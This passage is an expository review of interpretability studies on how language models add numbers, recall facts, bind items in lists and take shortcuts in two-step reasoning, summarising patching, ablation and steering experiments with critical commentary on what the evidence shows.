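Researchers can damage a pretrained language model or swap its activations, as they would in a small network, but they can't plant false sums in its training data. Since 2024, several groups have used these interventions to study how such models add. Their experiments have produced four accounts, none of which describes a simple switch from lookup to computation. In the first, many neurons each recognize a pattern in the numbers. In the second, separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds. In the third, the model represents numbers as positions on a set of dials. In the fourth, two paths find the answer's rough size and its last digit.

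### Neurons that recognize patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, chiefly Llama-3-8B. They patched activations from one calculation into another, such as from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =", and found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

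Most of the neurons in those MLP layers were unnecessary. Faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, and mean-ablated the others. They plotted the activation of each remaining neuron against the two numbers in the calculation. One neuron in layer 24 was highly active on subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and its output raised the logits of those results. Other neurons responded to only one of the two numbers, for example when it was even, and often passed this information to later layers without favouring any particular answer.

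Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics. A few heuristics together can determine the answer, though no single one does. Suppose three neurons are active on "226 − 68 =". The first raises the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, the second raises those of numbers ending in 8, and the third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two neurons both boost 158, 168 and 178, but the third boosts only 158 of these.

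Different calculations use different sets of neurons, and the sets overlap:

| Calculation | Result | First number is even | Result is between 150 and 180 | Result ends in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 226 − 68 | 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 225 − 69 | 156 | No | Yes | No |
| 226 − 28 | 198 | Yes | No | Yes |

The mechanisms therefore vary between inputs, but the calculations do not fall into two kinds with a mechanism for each. Every input also involves a mix of mechanisms, because several neurons with unrelated patterns contribute to the same answer.

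To find out how many neurons fit this description, the researchers compared each one with a long list of possible heuristics. If 1,000 calculations fit a pattern, a neuron counted as a match when at least 600 of the 1,000 calculations that activated it most also fit the pattern. By this standard they classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator (200 in each of 16 layers). The standard is strict for narrow patterns but lenient for broad ones. Half of all first numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would score about 50%, and a mild preference for even numbers would take it past 60%.

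Ablation gives better evidence than the labels. When Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on calculations that fitted its pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other calculations fell less. They say the damage wasn't greater because some neurons stay inactive on calculations that fit their pattern, and because the other heuristics still favour the right answer.

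They also chose which neurons to ablate separately for each calculation. They listed the heuristics that should apply, given the two numbers and the right answer, and ablated the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined. This supports the claim that each calculation depends on its own subset of neurons. Part of this effect is expected, though, because removing neurons that raise the logit of 158 will lower that logit however the network came to activate them.

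The researchers conclude that the models combine many memorized rules, rather than using a robust algorithm or memorizing individual answers. A single rule can cover thousands of inputs. With numbers up to 300, for example, 4,216 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, and one neuron responds to most of them. To do so, the neuron needs information about the difference between the two numbers. A weighted sum that counts the first number positively and the second negatively would provide this, so even a "memorized" rule involves some computation.

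### One group of neurons for each digit

Adding 347 and 231 involves no carries, so a network could add each column separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested whether language models do this. They ran the models on 1,000 sums without carries and measured how well each neuron's activation distinguished the digits in each column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all require 7 + 1 in the units column. A neuron that responds similarly to all three, and differently to sums with other units digits, may be helping to add that column. They used this measure to identify a group of neurons for each column.

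They then swapped activations between sums. In their example, they save the units group's activations while the model runs on 261 + 512 = 773, then insert them while it runs on 347 + 231 = 578. If the group controls only the units digit, the model should now output 573, with the 57 from 578 and the 3 from 773.

The table gives the share of 200 additions for which the answer changed to exactly the predicted number:

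| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Even a 33% success rate is notable because all three models write a three-digit answer as a single token, so the output format does not require them to treat the digits separately.

However, the groups aren't precise. Baeumel and colleagues tried several cutoffs for including neurons and reported the best one for each group, so the rates are somewhat optimistic. In Llama-3-8B, an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups. Swapping the units group in that model lowered the original answer's probability by 79 percentage points but raised the predicted answer's by only 31. Other mixtures of the two answers' digits gained 18 points. The remaining 30 must have gone to answers that aren't mixtures, so the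 swap often disrupted the calculation instead of changing one digit.

On this account, the model uses different mechanisms together on every input. All the groups contribute to each sum, and each produces a different part of the answer.

The arrangement also depends on how the model writes numbers. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit per token. When it produces the first digit of a three-digit answer, Baeumel and colleagues found a very large hundreds group, a tens group that shrank drastically after a few layers, and no units group. They suggest the tens group may be checking for a carry, as in the one-column lookahead that three of them had proposed earlier.

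### The carry as a separate signal

Columns stop being independent when a sum has a carry. To test this case, Baeumel and colleagues took the units group's activations from 347 + 415 = 762 and put them into 347 + 231 = 578. In the first sum, 7 + 5 produces a 2 and a carry. The answer to the second sum should change to 582 if the units group conveys both, or to 572 if it conveys only the digit.

Across 200 such pairs, answers like 572 gained the most probability, and answers like 582 gained significantly less. The pattern also held one column to the left. With the tens group's activations from 347 + 482, which equals 829, answers like 528 gained more than answers like 628. The researchers conclude that the model probably handles carries outside the digit groups.

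The way they chose the groups may have contributed to this result. None of the 1,000 sums they used had a carry, so a neuron active only when a carry occurs would have been inactive on all of them. It would not have distinguished any of the digits, so it could not have entered any group.

Wen and colleagues, who predicted where errors occur by modelling carries as a noisy continuous quantity, provide separate evidence for the division between digits and carries. They trained probes on the last layer of Qwen3-4B as it wrote a digit in the middle of a long sum. One probe recovered the last digit of the column's total before any carry was added, with 98.6% accuracy, and another recovered the incoming carry with 96.8% accuracy.

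The researchers then computed the answer's digits from the two probes and got 86.7% of them right. Using the true carry instead of the probe's estimate raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry was the less reliable signal.

The researchers also tried to change the carry by steering. If a column adds to 3, the model should write 4 when the incoming carry is 1 and 5 when it is 2. They took the direction from the average activation in the first case to the average in the second, and added varying amounts of it to individual activations. Correct answers changed at a strength of about 0.5. The activations for wrong answers lay between the two clusters, and those answers changed at 0.1 to 0.3.

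A continuous carry signal would produce this result, but the test is weak. In the last layer, a direction that leads from the 4s to the 5s will probably raise the logit of 5 whatever else it represents, and an activation near the boundary between two outputs needs only a small change to cross it. Wen and colleagues also say they have not located the full circuit that does the addition.

### Numbers as positions on dials

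Other research examines how models represent numbers before adding them. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on arithmetic relied on periodic components, parts of a number's representation that repeat at regular intervals as the number increases. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for similar components in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

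They propose that these models represent a number by its position on four circles and a line. On a circle with period T, the number a is at an angle of 360° × a/T. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, as one might turn the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Information about the answer |
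|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The other circles are useful alongside the one with period 100, where neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart and a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 2, neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that track whether a sum is odd or even. Ablating only those two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

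Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing its activation for that number with the one the helix predicts for the right number. The helix describes each number with nine values: a sine and cosine for each circle, plus the position on the line. At the best layer, patching in the helix's prediction raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activation for the right number. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. Nine directions chosen only to capture as much of the variation between activations as possible raised it by 6.13, so the helix is more than a convenient summary. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

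In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Each sum uses all the circles, so the model again uses the different mechanisms together on every input.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and they acknowledge that their algorithm may be one of several that a model uses. On three of five other numerical tasks, the helix did worse than the nine unconstrained directions. The exact shape of the representation is also unsettled. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared possible shapes for how GPT-J, a Llama model and a Pythia model represent the quantities involved in addition and multiplication. A ribbon had the most support in 24 of 33 cases and a torus, the surface of a ring,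 in eight.

The one hint of a difference between inputs is a sharp break at 100 in the main direction of variation in GPT-J's representations of numbers. This suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones, but it may still add them with the same circuit.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the attribution graphs from *Circuit Tracing* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from Anthropic, gets from "36 + 59" to 95. The graph has two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit.

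Suppose the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, and the other finds that it ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95, and the model doesn't need a separate step for the carry. But the first path's estimate must depend partly on the units digits, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can equal anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95.

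These mechanisms work in parallel, and neither can produce the answer alone, unlike a backup, which can replace the part that failed. If they work as described, damaging the estimate of size should produce errors with the right last digit, such as 85 or 105, while damaging the path for the last digit should produce near misses such as 94.

The diversity here lies within a single input. The model might still use a stored answer for "2 + 2".

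### Adding months with the neurons for numbers

In the studies so far, researchers chose one behaviour and looked for its parts. Feucht and colleagues instead found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for several tasks. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours.

To find the month six months after August, the model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February. It represents the months on a circle with a period of 12, so it could instead move halfway round the circle from August to February. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that some people might do it this way.

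The main evidence comes from patching between tasks at layer 18. When the researchers patched from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, they expected the output "February". Such patches produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14, and never a month.

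Patches from months gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, if we also count answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Numbers that differ by 100 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100, so one might expect the dials to produce this error. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds for these questions because the sums are always small.

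The patched directions came from a method trained to find the directions that carry the answer within each task. Such training can find directions that change the output even if the model doesn't normally use them. But the method was trained on each task separately, so it is harder to explain in this way why patches from one task to another worked.

The patches also showed where some errors arise. The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. When the researchers patched from month questions the model had answered incorrectly, the output was the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

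The shared adder depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18. Ablating them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. All but one of the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays or hours were among the 28. The 28 neurons form clusters that respond to sums with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and no cluster has a period of 7, 12 or 24.

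These neurons also help with the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Adding two angles involves products, as in the small networks trained on modular addition, and each neuron in Llama multiplies two signals. In one neuron with period 5, the first signal is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Both are strong for "six hours after 15:00". For hours, weekdays and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one signal that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the amount to add. In ordinary addition, both signals depended on both numbers in all 28, so the model uses the same neurons slightly differently.

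Feucht and colleagues also changed the answers by steering along periodic directions learned only from addition, but they had to make the signals ten times their normal strength. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a page on a personal website, reports a repeat of the experiment in which steering produced the intended answer 60% of the time on addition, compared with 4% by chance, and 65% of the time on months.

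Although the result covers a single model, it shows that how similar two tasks look is a poor guide to how many neurons they share. Subtraction seems closer to addition than calendar questions do, but Baeumel and colleagues found that the 100 highest-ranked neurons for addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B overlapped by only 9% to 20%, depending on the column. The two studies ranked neurons differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

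### One process in different descriptions

The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because the same neuron can fit several of them:

| The neuron is active when the result is | As a heuristic | As part of a digit group | As a periodic feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Divisible by 2 | Units | Period 2 |
| 10, 15, 20 and so on | Divisible by 5 | Units | Period 5 |
| 900 to 999 | Within a range | Hundreds | A long period |

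Baeumel and colleagues found an even-number neuron in their units group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in their hundreds group. They suggest that heuristics may be fragments of the digit groups, but they base this on a small study in which they inspected neurons by eye. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble the dials, because a dial with period 10 gives the last digit and dials with longer periods give the rough size.

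The three studies counted different things, so their numbers of neurons don't conflict. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons in one layer that write to the directions carrying the sum. Nikankin and colleagues selected the 200 neurons with the largest effect on the answer in each of 16 layers. Baeumel and colleagues included any neuron whose activity varied enough with a digit, which amounted to 60% of a layer.

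It is harder to say whether a collection of heuristics is an alternative to an algorithm. In the network that Doshi and colleagues trained on modular addition, each periodic neuron predicts the answer poorly on its own, but together the neurons add correctly. Someone examining them one at a time might also describe a bag of heuristics. An algorithm would be distinguished by patterns that fit together and cover every sum. The clusters with periods of 2, 5 and 10 look like such a system. However, Nikankin and colleagues apparently also matched some neurons to remainders after division by numbers such as 7, 11 and 13, which have no obvious role in adding decimal digits.

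Their analysis of errors doesn't settle this either. If the model failed because its heuristics didn't cover some calculations, the calculations it got wrong should have had fewer matching neurons than the ones it got right. On average they had more, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit, which could also happen if the model used an imprecise algorithm.

The two accounts predict different results for some interventions. In the carry test, for example, the last digit of 578 changes to 2. If the rest of the model holds the digits 5 and 7, the answer should be 572. If it holds a rough size of about 578, the answer should be 582, the nearest number ending in 2. Answers like 572 gained the most, which favours separate digits, at least in Llama-3-8B. But the accounts agree on many pairs. For instance, both predict 572 when the last digit of 575 changes to 2. Separating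 the pairs where they agree from those where they differ would make this a sharper test.

### The sums most likely to be memorized

All of these studies could be right about how models add and still miss a switch to lookup on the most familiar sums. The 100 additions of two single-digit numbers are the most likely to have stored answers. They make up 1% of the 10,000 sums with numbers up to 99 that Kantamneni and Tegmark used. They make up about 0.1% of sums with numbers up to 300, the range that Nikankin and colleagues used, so a random sample of 100 would usually contain none. Baeumel and colleagues used only three-digit numbers. If a model looked up sums like "2 + 2" and computed the rest, the averages in these studies would hardly change.

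We could test for this by comparing the sums that Llama-3.1-8B got right and wrong after Feucht and colleagues ablated the 28 neurons. The model still got 24% of sums right. If familiar sums are much more common among these than among the sums it got wrong, the model may have stored some of their answers. If the sums it got right are a random mixture, other neurons are probably doing part of the adding. Small sums might also be easier to compute with the remaining neurons, so the comparison should be between sums of similar size. For example, 25 + 25 is presumably more common in written text than 27 + 23.

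## Evidence from interventions: how language models recall facts

A model can calculate a sum, but it can't derive the capital of France from the word "France". To complete "The capital of France is" correctly, it must have stored something about the capital in training or found the answer in the prompt. Recalling a fact therefore almost certainly involves some lookup, but it is unclear whether the model has stored the fact itself or only a looser association that happens to give the right answer.

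When the subject is less famous, a model may quite plausibly be relying on a looser association instead of a stored fact about the subject. If it completes "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" with "Italy", it may have stored this man's nationality, or only that Giuseppe is an Italian name. It could also be guessing a common answer to this kind of question. Sometimes the prompt itself reveals the answer, as in "professionally plays the sport of ice", where the next word is "hockey" no matter who the player is. In an accuracy test, all of these correct answers count as recalled facts.

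### Sorting prompts by the source of the answer

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built datasets that separate these cases for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They sorted prompts into four kinds:

| Kind | How the researchers selected it | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known subject, correct and consistent answer, no sign of a surface cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore |
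| Surface cue | Invented subject, consistent answer, one type of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → Japan |
| Guess | Obscure subject, answer appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia (correct answer: Berlin) |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentence that doesn't continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → the |

An answer counted as consistent if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question. Wikipedia page views measured how well known a subject was.

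The researchers looked for three types of cue. The first was overlap between the subject and the answer, as when GPT-2 XL predicts that "Olre Hellspirit" was from "Hell". The second was a person's name that the model associates with a place, which they detected by prompting the model for the country or city where the name is common. The third was wording that produces the same answer whatever the name, as when "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" produces "Canada". They detected this by replacing the subject with a word like "He" and checking whether the model still predicted the same answer.

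These tests show that a cue was available, but not that the model used it. For example, a model asked where "Astrid Lindgren" is a common name might answer "Sweden" because it has stored facts about the writer. The tests also miss some cues. The name test covers only people, so completing "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" with "Japan" counts as exact recall, although Shibuya is a district of Tokyo. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters don't catch every case.

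They also applied the filters to CounterFact, a dataset used in much of the earlier research on fact recall. Of the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL was known to complete correctly, 510 contained a possible cue. About 478 concerned well-known subjects and had no detected cue. Some of those may still be guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so the researchers couldn't check for consistency.

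### What causal tracing found for each kind

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a form of activation patching. Researchers add noise to the embeddings of the subject, which usually makes the original answer less likely. They then restore the activation at one token and layer to its value in the normal run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. If noise lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.60 to 0.10, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.40, the restoration recovers 0.30 of the lost 0.50, or 60%.

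Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and concluded that those layers retrieve the fact. Saynova and colleagues got the same result only for exact recall. The late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most for guesses and ordinary text, and no position stood out for predictions based on surface cues.

They then traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 prompts with surface cues and 330 prompts where the model guessed. The average across the mixture again peaked at the subject's last token. Anyone who saw only this average would conclude that the middle layers retrieve the answers, although 67% of the prompts came from groups that don't support that conclusion.

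The raw measure makes this worse because it gives more weight to prompts where there is more to recover, as the usual formula for faithfulness does. Exact recall tends to produce the most confident answers, and it dominated the raw average for the mixture.

In a second experiment, the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the subject. This reduced the answer's probability by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. For surface cues the average effect was close to zero, partly because the block made answers based on the wording more likely and answers based on a person's name slightly less likely.

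The groups also differ in ways that have little to do with mechanism. For example, all the surface-cue prompts have invented subjects, and the researchers saw larger effects at the last token when they traced less probable answers. A small classifier used the tracing results to sort prompts into the four kinds with 72% to 78% accuracy (chance is 25%), but it may have relied partly on such differences.

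We also don't know whether the model switches between a stored fact and a cue or uses both. The prompts about invented people show only what it does when it has no stored nationality to recall. For a real Giuseppe, the fact might replace the cue, or both might raise the logit of "Italy". We could test this with well-known people whose names suggest the wrong country. If the cue still contributes, the logit of that country should be higher than for similar people whose names don't suggest it.

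### Adding the subject to the relation

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that fact recall consists of parallel contributions. They studied Pythia-2.8b on 106 prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", which has a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (being in a country). The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so they could convert each output into logits separately. They also split each attention head's output by the tokens it came from.

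Some heads take information mostly from the subject and promote things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others take it mostly from the relation and promote many countries. A third group does both, and the MLP layers at the last token add a general boost to words of the right type. With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| Possible answer | Logits from the subject | Logits from the relation | Total |
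|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The subject alone leaves Rome and Italy tied, and the relation alone leaves Italy and Spain tied. Only Italy gets both contributions.

A real head in layer 23 shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Its contributions for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" were:

| Possible answer | Logits from the subject | Logits from the relation | Total |
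|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.229 | 0.305 | 1.531 |
| France | 1.176 | 0.416 | 1.589 |
| Paris | 1.081 | 0.347 | 1.427 |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums, presumably because the head also attends to the start of the prompt.) This head would rank "French" above "France" based on the subject alone, but the relation's contribution puts "France" ahead.

Researchers commonly measure logit differences, which can hide the relation's contribution. In the invented example, Italy's logit minus Spain's is 5 − 2 = 3, and all of this difference comes from the subject, because the relation raises both countries' logits equally. Chughtai and colleagues make the same point about the indirect-object task. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" shows what selects the right name, but not what makes the model produce a name at all.

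The best evidence that the contributions are parallel is that some persist when they are useless. A head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt asks which country he is from. Conversely, when the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with those heads' outputs for a different subject, average performance on questions about sports didn't fall. A few heads attend more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city, which is a mild form of gating, but these heads seemed relatively unimportant.

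How much each type of head contributes varies with the question. When the researchers removed the direct contribution of the relation heads, the loss (which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability) rose by 710% on questions about which country a landmark is in, but by only 11% on questions about the main nutrient in a food. Removing the direct contribution of the subject heads raised the loss by 250% on the landmark questions and 191% on the food questions. The exact figures depend on where the researchers drew the boundary between types of head, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

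The two contributions may also be less separate in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the words of the relation. Earlier layers had copied information about the player to those words. When the researchers blocked this copying, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player.

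An additive mechanism could also explain some guesses. If a model has stored nothing useful about a subject, the relation would still contribute to the sum, and the model would output a plausible country. Guesses and recalled facts would then come from the same mechanism, with the subject's contribution missing from the guesses. Chughtai and colleagues didn't test this, since they used only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. They also left out questions that chain two facts.

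### How often the subject and answer occur together

A model may use a shared method to read out many stored facts of the same type. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* tested for one such method, a linear map of the form

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the model's representation of the subject at a middle layer and o is its representation of the answer at the end. A single matrix W and vector b have to work for a whole relation, such as the one from countries to their capitals. The individual facts must still be stored somewhere, since the map can only extract what s already contains.

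To test a map, the researchers used it to edit the subject's representation, for example so that the model would say Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They treated a relation as nearly perfectly linear if over 90% of such edits worked. This happened consistently when the subjects and answers occurred together often enough in the training data:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per subject-answer pair |
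|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, where the researchers could examine earlier stages of training, it didn't matter when a relation passed the threshold. The success of the edits correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer occurred together (0.82) than with how often the subject occurred by itself (0.66).

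These thresholds don't show that a model switches from one way of recalling a fact to another at a particular count. Some relations had good linear maps below the threshold. The counts are also averages over a whole relation, so a relation with an average of 2,000 might include one pair that occurs 3,900 times and another that occurs 100 times. Because the study compared whole relations, a switch between common and rare facts within one relation might not show up in its results.

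A model can handle a relation well without a good linear map for it. With five solved examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits worked. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model must get many of these answers in a way that one linear map doesn't capture, but how it does so is unknown.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

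The prompt can also supply an answer that conflicts with the model's memory. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model completed all of these facts correctly without the first sentence, but ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases when that sentence was included.

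The logits of the true answer, "Apple", and the false answer, "Google", both rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end, with "Google" higher after the fifth layer. The model seems to run two mechanisms in parallel and give the answer with the larger total. However, the rising logit for "Apple" is weak evidence of memory, because the words "was developed by" could raise the logit of any company. Attention heads influenced the outcome more than MLP layers did. The heads that favoured "Apple" worked mainly by lowering the logit of "Google", and they attended to the word "Google" itself. Increasing a few of these attention values made "Apple" considerably more competitive.

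Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that attention heads were much less specialized in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Memory and context may still compete in that model, but each is unlikely to depend on only a few heads.

### Three ways to find an item in a list

Sometimes the answer can only come from the prompt. Consider "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The model has to connect each person with the right item, which researchers call binding. Earlier studies, mostly with two or three pairs, suggested that models do this by position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found three ways of retrieving the answer:

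- The positional mechanism finds that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the item from the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name "Tim" to retrieve the item bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to "tea" that an earlier step has already retrieved.

A question like "Who loves tea?" requires something like the reflexive mechanism, because a token can only attend to itself and earlier tokens. "Tim" comes before "tea" in the sentence, so the model can't store "tea" at the position of "Tim" and then find "Tim" by searching for a name labelled with "tea".

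On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on a second list: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They saved the residual stream at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the run on the first list. Each mechanism now predicts a different output:

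| Information in the patched activation | Answer from the first list |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | tea |

The experiment used lists of 20 groups with three items in each. In gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, position almost alone determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, which suggests that the model's information about position was imprecise there.

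The other two mechanisms mattered most in the middle of the list. The model used mainly the reflexive mechanism when the question asked for the first item in a group, mainly the lexical one when it asked for the last, and both when it asked for the middle item. A circuit found with questions about one end of the list might therefore fail on questions about the middle, and a transfer test could check this.

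In the example, a pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" itself would have the same effect, so the researchers changed the second list to make its answer "cod", which isn't in the first list. Patching at the same layer no longer made the model output the second list's answer, as we would expect if the activation held a pointer with nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did produce "cod", so the model wasn't suppressing words absent from the first list.

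#### Predicting the model's answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the item in group i:

logit(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by position, name and pointer. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref can also differ between groups.

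Suppose the answer is in group 10, and the positional part contributes 2 to that group and 1.8 to each of its neighbours. If we ignore the other groups, the right answer has a probability of 38%. If the lexical part adds 3 to group 10 alone, the probability rises to 92%.

The researchers fitted the formula to the results of patching with every combination of p, l and r, and tested it on combinations they had held out. They scored its predictions from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the predicted probabilities match the model's exactly:

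| Prediction based on | First item in group | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All but the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| All but the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

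The paper emphasizes that the full formula scores 0.95, while the older view that models use position alone scores 0.44 on average. This comparison overstates how much the other two mechanisms add, because the older view's low score is partly due to putting all the probability on one group. Spreading the probability across groups in a bell curve raises the score to between 0.69 and 0.84 without either of the other mechanisms.

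We also can't tell from the scores whether the mechanisms work in parallel on each input, because the researchers averaged the probabilities from 150 runs for each combination of p, l and r. If position determined the answer in half of those runs and the name in the other half, the average would be the same as if both had contributed equally to every run.

Other results make it more likely that the mechanisms work in parallel. The lexical mechanism contributed more when it pointed near the group indicated by position, and less when it pointed near the group indicated by the reflexive mechanism, which is easier to explain if the mechanisms are active together. But their weights change so much along the list that the model comes close to switching between them, relying almost entirely on position at the ends and on a mixture in the middle.

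The same general pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers also lengthened the texts by putting filler sentences between the groups. In gemma-2-2b-it, as the filler grew to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. They suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. The match is only partial, because position became nearly useless for all groups in the first half of the list except the first, but remained more useful in the second half.

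## Evidence from interventions: multi-step reasoning and its shortcuts

A language model may have stored that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it could use the first fact to get from "Dallas" to "Texas" and the second to get from "Texas" to "Austin". But many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so training may also have linked the two cities directly. The model could then answer "Austin" without working out the state. This shortcut is a single lookup, while the two-step route is a computation made up of two lookups.

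### Two routes on one prompt

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both routes on this prompt. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The shortcut and this chain operate in parallel, like the two paths for 36 + 59.

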